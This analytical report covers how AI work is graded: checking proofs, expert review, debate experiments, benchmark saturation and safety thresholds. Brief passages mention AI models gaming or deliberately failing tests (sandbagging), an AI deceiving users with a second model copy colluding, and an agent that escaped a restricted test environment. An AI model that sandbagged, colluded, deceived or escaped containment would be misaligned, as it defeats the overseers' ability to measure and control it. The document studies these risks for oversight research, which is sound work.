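The improvement amounts to about three errors. With only 24 errors, the margin of error on a recall of 0.66 is about plus or minus 19 percentage points, and Barkallah and colleagues describe the test as very small. Only three of its 16 proofs are correct, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would reject a correct proof. They also excluded one AI system's solutions, because they had too many errors, and every proof on which the referees disagreed. The remaining cases are probably clearer than those a referee usually faces.

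Repeating the check helped less than it would have if the runs were independent. Two independent runs that each found 66% of the errors would together find 88%, but repeated runs found only 71%. The runs shared one rewritten version of the proof, so they would all miss any error that the rewriting had hidden. On a larger test of 100 research papers, with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, a smaller model still missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs.

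The method is still useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose 56 of the 560 papers without a formal proof each contain one fatal error, and the checker finds two thirds of them. Experts can go straight to the flagged passages and confirm the errors in about 37 papers. About 19 flawed papers would remain among the other 523, so the share with a fatal error falls from 10% to under 4%. That error rate may be low enough for a mathematician choosing what to study, but not for one about to spend a year building on a theorem.

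Barkallah and colleagues argue for pseudo-formalization partly because full formalization can take months or years. Armstrong's experience suggests that this estimate is already out of date in some fields. Where a full Lean proof takes two days, it is the better choice because it guarantees that the steps are valid. Pseudo-formalization then matters most for subjects that Lean's library does not yet cover.

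### Faster output in software

Programmers faced a similar problem earlier, with little visible damage so far. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer, but the share of changes that were later reverted did not rise.

This is good evidence that output can grow quickly without a visible collapse in quality, but if the share of bad changes stays constant, their number still grows. If 2% of changes are bad, a developer who goes from 100 changes to 200 makes four bad ones instead of two. A reversal also requires someone to notice the fault and think it worth undoing. Code that works but is hard to maintain may stay in place for years.

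Software also has advantages that most written mathematics lacks. Tests can catch many faults before a change goes into use, and a team can often restore the old version in minutes. OpenAI could withdraw three papers easily because they were a day old. If other mathematicians had spent a year building on them, the same sign error would have taken much more work to correct.

### Truth now, understanding later

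Many mathematicians object to measuring progress by the number of solved problems, even when the solutions are right. In September 2026, before OpenAI's large release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because the real goal is understanding and solving the problems is only a proxy for it.

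The argument is that open problems are useful largely because of what people learn while working on them. A conjecture may stand for decades while attempts to prove it produce new methods and questions. If a model supplies a correct proof that nobody can follow, mathematicians know the conjecture is true, but they may have no better idea what to try next. Nicholas Williams made a similar point in response to the October release, adding that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

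There is also a strong case for using machine-checked results immediately. Mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting the author and referees, and a Lean check is more reliable than either at finding an invalid step. Many number theory papers prove results by assuming that Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function, do not exist. The 199-page paper rules them out. Once an expert has confirmed that the formal statement covers what an earlier paper assumes, that paper's author can drop the assumption without understanding the new proof. Leech and colleagues report that other work already builds on the new result.

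The medallists' objection counts against treating a collection of certificates as finished mathematics, but not against this use. Someone still has to explain the proofs before others can adapt their methods. That work is slow, and most of it starts only after the result is out. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI.

Students at the California Institute of Technology changed a contest for the same reason. They had planned for 100 teams to use AI on open problems, but thousands of people signed an open letter against the event. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organizers and some of their critics then agreed that teams would instead look for new proofs of old results, including one whose 1963 proof ran more than 250 pages and filled a journal issue. Under the new plan, teams had 40 hours to work on the problems, and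 some had two more months to revise and write up their results.

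## Can experts grade work that is better than their own?

Experts can often recognize a right answer that they could not have found, especially if it comes with evidence they can check. In one experiment, specialists who had misjudged a claim accepted an AI system's correct verdict on it 80% of the time. But experts cannot notice an error they share with the AI, and on some questions they can neither find the right answer nor recognize it.

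### Finding an answer and recognizing one

DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's research, describes a simulated patient who had weak legs, fell repeatedly, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve disorders and missed the cause. Microsoft's diagnostic system identified scurvy as a possibility because the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed the diagnosis, so a physician who would never have thought of scurvy could still check the answer by reading the test result.

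Sometimes experts can neither find the right answer nor recognize it when they see it. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* covers 90 patients who waited a median of 7.6 years from their first symptoms to the end of their evaluation. If an AI system had named the right disease in the first year, when no test could confirm it, the physicians would have had little basis for choosing that suggestion over several other plausible ones.

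Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, because a search has to consider thousands of possibilities and a check only one. Checking gets harder when the claim is that something does not exist. One contrary study would refute the claim that no published study contradicts a result, but confirming the claim requires searching the whole literature. Long reports and proofs have the same problem, because a grader has to rule out errors everywhere. Confirming one specific fault is usually much easier than ruling out all faults, and several of the aids for weaker graders rely on this.

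### Grading diagnoses with and without the answer

Most medical AI models receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In the study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI and the physicians started with only a short summary. They had to ask questions and order tests, and another language model with the full case file supplied the findings.

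Microsoft's diagnostic system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians were mostly generalists working alone, so a team of specialists might have done better.

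Microsoft could score the answers because the journal had published the true diagnoses. *AgentClinic*, which presents another test that uses the journal's case challenges, notes that each comes with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. An earlier version of the Microsoft study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), used a model to compare each answer with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least four, which meant that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Physicians also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on only five.

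So grading was easy with the answer in hand. Without it, a panel of three physicians could have written its own answer key by majority vote. If each is right 36% of the time and they make mistakes independently, at least two of them find the right diagnosis in

0.36³ + 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 ≈ 30%

of cases. A perfect AI system would match the panel's majority on only those cases, so it would look worse than a single physician really is.

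The panel would do better to examine the AI's reasoning and test results, which in the scurvy case would have been enough. Nobody has reported how well physicians would do this across all 304 cases, and it would be hard for them to improve on simply trusting the system. A panel that accepted every diagnosis would be right 83% of the time. If it instead caught half of the wrong diagnoses but also rejected a tenth of the right ones, it would be right

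0.83 × 0.9 + 0.17 × 0.5 ≈ 83%

of the time, which is no better. A hospital might still want the second panel, because missing a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than questioning a right one.

### Specialists as labelers and as auditors

*DeepFact* tested how well experts judge alone and how well they respond to a challenge. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists with peer-reviewed publications in their area. AI systems wrote long research reports on questions the specialists had proposed, and the specialists then judged whether individual claims in the reports agreed with the scientific literature.

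The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the test claims. For 120 of these, they took a real sentence and planted an error, such as a misread result or an overly general conclusion. The other 23 were narrow claims they had checked against the cited source. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, but the specialists did not know what share contained errors. Their score therefore mainly reflects how often they noticed a planted error, and they may do better on ordinary claims.

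An AI checker then judged the same claims. When it disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its evidence, and a specialist decided which side had the better case. Over three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3%, and then 90.9%.

The table shows what happened in the first round, with the published percentages converted into numbers of claims.

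| Specialist alone | AI checker | Claims | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 64 |
| right | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 32 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

The checker alone was right on 104 claims and the specialists alone on 87, but together they were right on 115. The specialists accepted 32 of the checker's 40 good corrections and rejected 19 of its 23 bad ones, so they were much better at settling disagreements than at finding errors themselves. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the checker had wrong, because when an expert and an AI checker give the same wrong verdict, no disagreement prompts a second look.

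Settling disputes was also faster than checking claims unaided. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim in such a report can take hours, and the whole benchmark took over 400 expert hours. On the test claims, experts spent 65.5% of their time on the unaided first pass and the rest on three rounds of disputes. Each dispute took a little over half as long as an unaided check in the first round and less than a third as long in the next two, partly because the specialists were growing more familiar with the reports.

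Experts may not need to settle every dispute. When Huang and colleagues replayed the experiment using a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, the final accuracy was 89.5%, only 1.4 points lower than with all of them. With a quarter of the disputes, it was 76.2%.

### Critiques

An AI critique gives the grader a specific objection to check. Experiments in 2022 and 2024 showed that critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes invented flaws. *DeepFact* provides stronger evidence about experts, because each challenge was in effect a critique of a specialist's verdict.

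In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when critiques help. They used programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the first model defend its own solution.

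In three of the five groups of models, the critic raised the judge's macro F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points. Macro F1 gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, and judges in these groups mostly improved by accepting fewer wrong ones. The other two groups showed no clear benefit. Their critics were about as good as their judges at spotting errors, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five groups, it is hard to separate these two causes from each other or from general ability.

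Letting the models answer each other's arguments made no measurable difference. If the same is true of human graders, a developer should give them one good critique instead of a longer exchange.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. A false answer must rest on at least one false step, and the opposing model can point to it, so the judge has to understand only that step. The method fails if the dishonest model makes an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw. Theorists proposed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce this risk.

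Early debate experiments often hid a text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. Debate helped these judges, partly by giving them information they lacked. It helped less when the judge could also see the text.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant test with 507 human judges. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The judges first chose between a true and a false statement. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

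| What the judges used | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate are statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages in the second row are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a score of 57.6% could be due to guessing. The weighted vote did better, but it required several people to judge each question.

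The judges were also laypeople, and experts might follow the arguments better. Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

All of these aids seem to work less well as the gap in ability grows. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared debate with three other forms of oversight. Debate worked best at any given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

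### Splitting the judgment into parts

A grader who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. PaperBench's rubrics break work into parts, as does the pseudo-formalization of proofs, which helped a model find more errors.

Splitting a report into small claims works less well when the evidence for a claim is spread over a long document. Huang and colleagues compared four fact-checking programs with their own agent, all using GPT-4.1. Most of the programs split a report this way and look for matching passages online, while the agent reads the whole report and queries full papers. The four programs were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time, and the agent 83.4%. The programs often rejected true claims because no single passage confirmed them.

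The agent also searched more thoroughly, so splitting is not the only reason for the difference. And versions of the same agent had helped revise the benchmark's answers, which probably favors it. Still, the result is a warning for people who write rubrics, because a report can pass every small check and draw a conclusion its sources don't support.

### Grading without anyone's opinion

Test builders can avoid the limits of expert graders by using something else to decide whether an answer is correct. For proofs, they can use the proof assistant Lean. The table lists other methods and how long they take.

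| Method | What settles the verdict | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment or medical test | the result | minutes to years |
| Forecast | the event | until the date in the question |
| Open problem with a checking program | the program | often seconds to check, but perhaps years until a system solves one |
| Optimization task | a measured quantity, such as speed | one run of the solution |
| Game between AI systems | the rules | many games if the systems are close |

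Outcomes are the most general of these, and their delays vary the most. The faster AI model in the rare disease study needed five seconds per case, but scoring an answer it gave when the patient first fell ill might have required waiting more than seven years. Adding graders does not shorten the wait, but waits can overlap, so a hundred forecasts about next year can all be scored after one year. Test builders can ask about next week instead, but then they learn little about long-range judgment.

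Outcomes can also mislead, because patients sometimes recover after a wrong diagnosis or die after a right one, so researchers need many cases. In Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, real patients will use the diagnostic system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. Unless the researchers also follow what happens to the patients, they will again be judging the system against the opinions of physicians it may outperform.

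Unsolved problems with a checking program can test AI systems beyond the level of human experts, but if every system fails, the test cannot distinguish between them. Epoch AI points to optimization tasks, which also score partial progress, as another way to go beyond human experts. In AlgoTune, for example, AI systems try to make numerical programs run faster. PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve a language model by training it further. A system can pass the best human result on such a task and keep improving. The main effort comes before grading, in building the task and choosing a quantity worth improving.

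Games need no answer key either. A test builder needs about 400 games to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even match, and computers can play them at the same time. The result shows which system plays better, but not whether either gives sound medical advice.

### Do human verdicts lose their value?

Human verdicts can still be useful once AI systems do better than the graders. In *DeepFact*, the specialists were less accurate than the first AI checker (61% against 73%), but when they reviewed its challenges, the resulting verdicts were better than either had produced alone, because the specialists and the checker made different mistakes.

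But that advantage may disappear as AI improves. Suppose the specialists keep their first-round habits, accepting 80% of good corrections and resisting 83% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right on a share a of the claims, the accuracy after review is

0.61a + 0.61 × 0.83 × (1 − a) + 0.39 × 0.80a ≈ 0.50 + 0.42a.

Specialist review then improves on the AI's own verdicts only if the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, reviewed verdicts are right only 91% of the time, because the specialists reject more good corrections than bad ones.

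The real threshold could be higher, since better systems may also present better evidence. Even so, Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors settle most future disputes and to bring experts back for periodic checks. Model graders weaker than the system they grade have a similar problem, which is why they can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half.

The calculation also assumes that the AI is trying to give correct answers. If it might be deceiving its users, an expert who catches only some errors is still useful, because a second copy of the same model checking the work might join in the deception. This is a reason to keep some human review even after it stops improving average accuracy, though the debate results suggest that people are not hard to mislead.

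The opposing view is that human verdicts still matter for questions about goals, usefulness and values, because people's reactions partly determine what a good answer is. This premise is plainly true in some cases. An AI system may predict more accurately than any physician that one treatment will add six months of life and another will cause less pain, but the patient's preference decides which is better for that patient.

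*EuroExec* (2026) seems to support this view for business advice. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 professionals write and grade 413 tasks based on real European business decisions. Grading took more than 4,000 hours because two experts each spent about five hours per task reading six models' answers. Expert-written answers met the test's standard 92.4% of the time, compared with 56.9% for the best model, Claude Fable 5. The graders preferred the human answer to every model's answer 74% of the time.

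However, this comparison covers only 33 tasks, and it favors the humans because the people who wrote the human answers had also written the tasks and their checklists. The tasks had also been rewritten until an AI model failed enough of the checklist. The human answers met 94.9% of the checklist items and Fable 5's met 61.9%, but their scores on the general rubric were much closer, at 4.33 and 4.14 out of 5. The experiment shows that models often miss what a particular expert considers essential, but it does not show that they give worse advice.

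Graders' preferences would still matter even if the models were better advisers, but Arnal and colleagues found that two graders often had different preferences. Their preference rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.34, so, assuming no ties, they ordered two answers the same way about 67% of the time. On rankings based on the checklists, they agreed about 72% of the time. One expert's ranking is therefore weak evidence of what other clients or colleagues would want, and a developer needs verdicts from many people to learn what a profession values.

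The case for human verdicts also depends on people understanding what they are choosing. A client may love a legal memo whose main argument is wrong, and a patient may choose a treatment because of a mistaken belief about its side effects. Their preferences are still their own, but their verdicts on the work are unreliable until someone checks the facts. If AI systems become better than experts at checking facts, they can do the checking and leave the choice to the person affected.

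The person whose values matter is often not an expert. A lawyer can say whether a contract is valid, but the client decides how much risk to accept. The argument from values is therefore a strong reason to keep people involved but a weaker reason to keep expert graders. Judgments about values could also be easier to collect, because far more people can say what they want from a contract than can judge whether it is valid.

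## Do expert-graded tests arrive in time for decisions about new models?

Expert-graded tests can arrive in time if the tasks, experts and rules are ready before the model is, but a test built from scratch often comes too late. Anthropic published a safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and one of Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, then introduced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). First Proof's second batch took 88 days from announcement to results. At that pace, a similar test announced on 1 September would have produced results 19 days after the November launch.

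A test can also be ready on time and then wear out before anyone can replace it.

### How long a hard test lasts

When researchers published the multiple-choice test MMLU in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to Understanding AI, which puts the highest legitimate score at about 93% because some of the questions contain errors. GPQA lasted about two years. FrontierMath Tier 4, for which experts write the problems and a program marks the answers, lasted 14 months. The best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Some of that rise may come from Epoch AI's repairs to faulty problems.

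The time spent building a test comes out of its useful life. Let H be the amount of AI progress that would saturate the test, measured from the day its builders choose the difficulty. If AI advances by r each month and the test takes B months to build, it will be useful for

H / r − B

months after launch. A test with room for 24 months of progress that takes six months to build lasts 18 months. If progress doubles in speed, it lasts only six. This is close to what happened to the pace of AI. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

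### Why safety policies need tests that models fail

Several AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone design a new biological weapon. To release a model without those safeguards, the company has to show that the model's ability is below the policy's threshold. The usual way is to find an easier task that any dangerous model could do, and show that the new model can't do it.

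Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of having the dangerous ability, and models with the ability pass the test 95% of the time. The table shows how much the test result changes that 20%, depending on how often models without the ability also pass.

| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (new test) | 1% | 70% |
| 90% (saturated test) | 11% | 21% |

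Nearly every model passes a saturated test, so a pass adds little information. A model that passes may still be safe, but the company has to show that some other way. A test that every system fails can't rank them, but it is ideal for setting an upper bound on their abilities, as long as the failures are real. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognize when they are being evaluated, so a model might also fail on purpose.

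In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the length of task it completes half of the time, at 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. The model had succeeded on over 80% of the tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limits. With only ten very long tasks, a system that passes five could have a true pass rate on such tasks anywhere from 19% to 81%.

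Claude Mythos Preview was the first model with a measured time horizon above 16 hours, the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. The Decoder reported that METR was still developing longer tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper bound. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based this on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

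### Will any existing test still give an upper bound?

There is a case for expecting this problem to spread to every fixed benchmark:

1. A safety policy needs a test that the newest model fails.
2. The best models now pass most of the tests that earlier models failed.
3. Harder tests cost more (the human baselines alone can cost over $1 million) and take so long to build that models may saturate them before they are finished.
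4. The alternatives are slower or require more trust. Studies of AI assistance take months, outside forecasters may lack important information, and a developer's employees have an interest in the answer.

If AI keeps improving at its early-2026 pace, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be enough to rule out dangerous abilities in the best systems.

Evidence from the second half of 2026 has mostly supported this forecast. But AI systems still clearly fail some tests, mostly ones that experts grade. None of the 135 AI submissions in *Into the Unknown* met the scientists' standard, and the authors who graded the two papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both. These results show a limit to how well current agents do open-ended research. They are less reassuring about abilities that don't require research skill, such as breaking into a computer network. A submission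 that misses one requirement could also still be useful to a laboratory.

Test builders can also extend the range of measurement by using unsolved problems, as Epoch AI has done. Companies can do so by trying a model on real work they need done anyway, or in a simulated business with no maximum score. But a safety policy would still have to specify which result counts as dangerous, and a high profit in a simulated shop has no obvious connection to weapons.

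It would also be wrong to extend the pattern in mathematics to every ability. In both theorem proving and chess, the rules are fixed and a computer can check the result. AI could be far better than people at both and still be bad at running a laboratory.

Once a model has a dangerous ability, though, an accurate test won't rule it out, and the company will need safeguards instead of a better test.

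### Staff surveys and system cards

Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on the tests that Anthropic used to rule out a stricter safety category for earlier models. Anthropic therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said it could not.

Such a survey is fast because all 16 people can answer on the same day, and at half an hour each they need eight hours in total. They can also draw on their experience of working with the model, which may show more than a short test. But they were few, and they work for the company that wants to release the model. Even if all 16 said no and were a random sample of a large staff, it would not be very surprising if up to 17% of their colleagues disagreed.

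Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). The following month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model, judged the model's research ability to be below the threshold because it was far from being able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and because internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of development.

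It is hard to tell whether that pace has doubled. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have concluded that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had far more access than usual, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate or easily settle the disagreement.

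For biological risk, Anthropic distinguishes between helping someone with basic training make a known weapon (CB-1) and replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 places the model in CB-1, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic still uses experts to make this judgment. For Mythos 5.2, 32 participants each worked with the model for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, with 16 people assigned to rare-earth metals and 16 to viruses that infect bacteria. That took up to 512 hours in total before graders scored the reports. Twenty-seven participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the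 model often overestimated how new an idea was.

This exercise shows that experts can evaluate a model within a normal release schedule if the task takes two days and the organizers can recruit people in time. The comparison with unaided work is weaker because it relies on estimates by the graders and participants. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision not to place Mythos 5.2 in the higher category, but objects that Anthropic has not clearly said what score would have changed it.

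Noticing the models' remaining weaknesses also takes an expert. In a more open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. *METR*, a page of notes on Mythos Preview's assessment, describes an earlier test in which that model rediscovered four of five key ideas from an unpublished machine-learning project but judged the quality of ideas poorly and was overconfident in its conclusions. As models pass the tests that a program can grade, the case that they are below a threshold depends more on experts finding these failures of judgment.

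### Studies of how much AI helps

A controlled study would better measure how much a model helps. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results, so they do not have to guess how those with AI would have done alone.

It also needs many participants. Suppose 20% of people can complete a laboratory task without AI and 40% can with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

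7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 78

people. If the task takes 40 hours, the two groups together work about 6,200 hours. More participants make the result more precise, but a task that takes eight weeks in a laboratory still takes eight weeks.

AIxBio's 2025 study of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons took months. Anthropic published three model assessments in ten weeks, so a result like that will usually describe a model its developer has already replaced. The result can still provide a lower bound on how much the newer model helps, because if an old model helped people a lot, a better one probably will too. But if the old model made no difference, the result can't show that the new one is safe.

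METR has also had difficulty with these studies in software. Its first study, in 2025, found no significant gain in developers' productivity. The method later became less reliable, and METR began to consider surveys and observational data instead. In its May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR doubts that the effect is so large. Surveys are much faster than controlled studies, but people may not know how well they would have worked without AI.

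### What outside testers run short of

In July 2026, some outside testers said developers were giving them days to study a model before release, down from weeks in the past (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). More experts would solve only part of this problem.

| What is short | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | grading hundreds of long answers | a panel recruited in advance |
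| Computing | larger tests of hacking ability | more money or free use of the model |
| Access | several testers sharing one connection with a usage cap | permission from the developer |
| Time before release | days instead of weeks | earlier testing or a later release |

Grading a model on GDPval takes about 2,000 expert hours. If graders work six hours a day, 34 of them can finish in ten business days, but finishing in three days takes 112 graders. Either schedule is possible for a large profession with a standing panel, but not realistic for a field with 40 qualified people or for testers who have to start recruiting when the model arrives.

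METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR based its preliminary assessment mainly on this information and previous trends, and ran only a few tests of its own.

Some testers are limited by access to models rather than by expert grading. The UK's AI Security Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although government researchers had tested earlier systems at several stages of development (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Chan told Axios that testers depend on voluntary access, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. Chan also attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable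 to that of its own risk teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

Test materials can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone runs it.

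Earlier testing would give experts more time. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, another testing organization, argues for it because a dangerous model could already cause harm during training or inside the company. However, the testers would see an unfinished model. METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the launch. That was enough time for a small expert-graded test, but someone would have had to check whether later training had changed the result.

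The developer can also delay the release until the grading is finished. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. But a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### A measure that needs no graders

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. If the correct tokens received probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss and the perplexity are

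loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. A computer can calculate perplexity on new text as soon as the first stage of training ends, without experts, rubrics or an answer key. Perplexity also has no fixed score at which it saturates, though nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

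Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea a week later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

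Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

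OpenAI's models differ in capability in ways that loss doesn't capture. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026)). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A perplexity limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but could miss a subtler one. Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies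 toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behavior.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as part of a larger agreement. They think auditors would probably catch the worst cheating and that a flawed common standard could be improved over time. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended.

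Perplexity also does not show what a model can do, as Pachocki acknowledges. If a model's perplexity falls from 4 to 3.8, someone still has to find out whether it can now help design a weapon. Kaplan would track other measures too, including a model's overall capability after all its training. A score for overall capability usually combines results from many benchmarks by placing models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. Such a scale can place a new model accurately only if it includes tests that the model sometimes fails.

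## Would expert grading slow down AI research done by AI?

Expert grading would slow AI-run research only where the next step has to wait for an expert's judgment. Much of the work of improving AI models can continue without one, because a program can measure the result. Expert grading is more likely to delay choosing what to study and deciding whether a new model is safe.

### Where a research cycle needs a verdict

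Suppose an AI system is looking for a better way to choose training data. It proposes dropping duplicate web pages, writes the code, and trains a small language model on the rest. It then compares this model with one trained on all the pages and recommends whether to use the filter for the next large model.

| Step | What a program can check | What an expert might have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | whether similar papers exist | whether it is worth the computing time |
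| Code | whether the tests pass | whether the code does what the proposal describes |
| Experiment | the model's score | usually nothing |
| Analysis | whether the reported numbers match the logs | whether the comparison was fair |
| Decision | whether the gain exceeds a set threshold | whether the change is useful and safe |

A laboratory can avoid many of these verdicts by running the experiment instead, since a $50 experiment is cheaper than asking an expert whether the idea is promising. The automated search in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* found its faster training method by running experiments in this way. Someone will probably still want to approve an experiment that costs $10 million before it runs.

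Some research tasks don't need expert grading. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR scored them by the script's running time and randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

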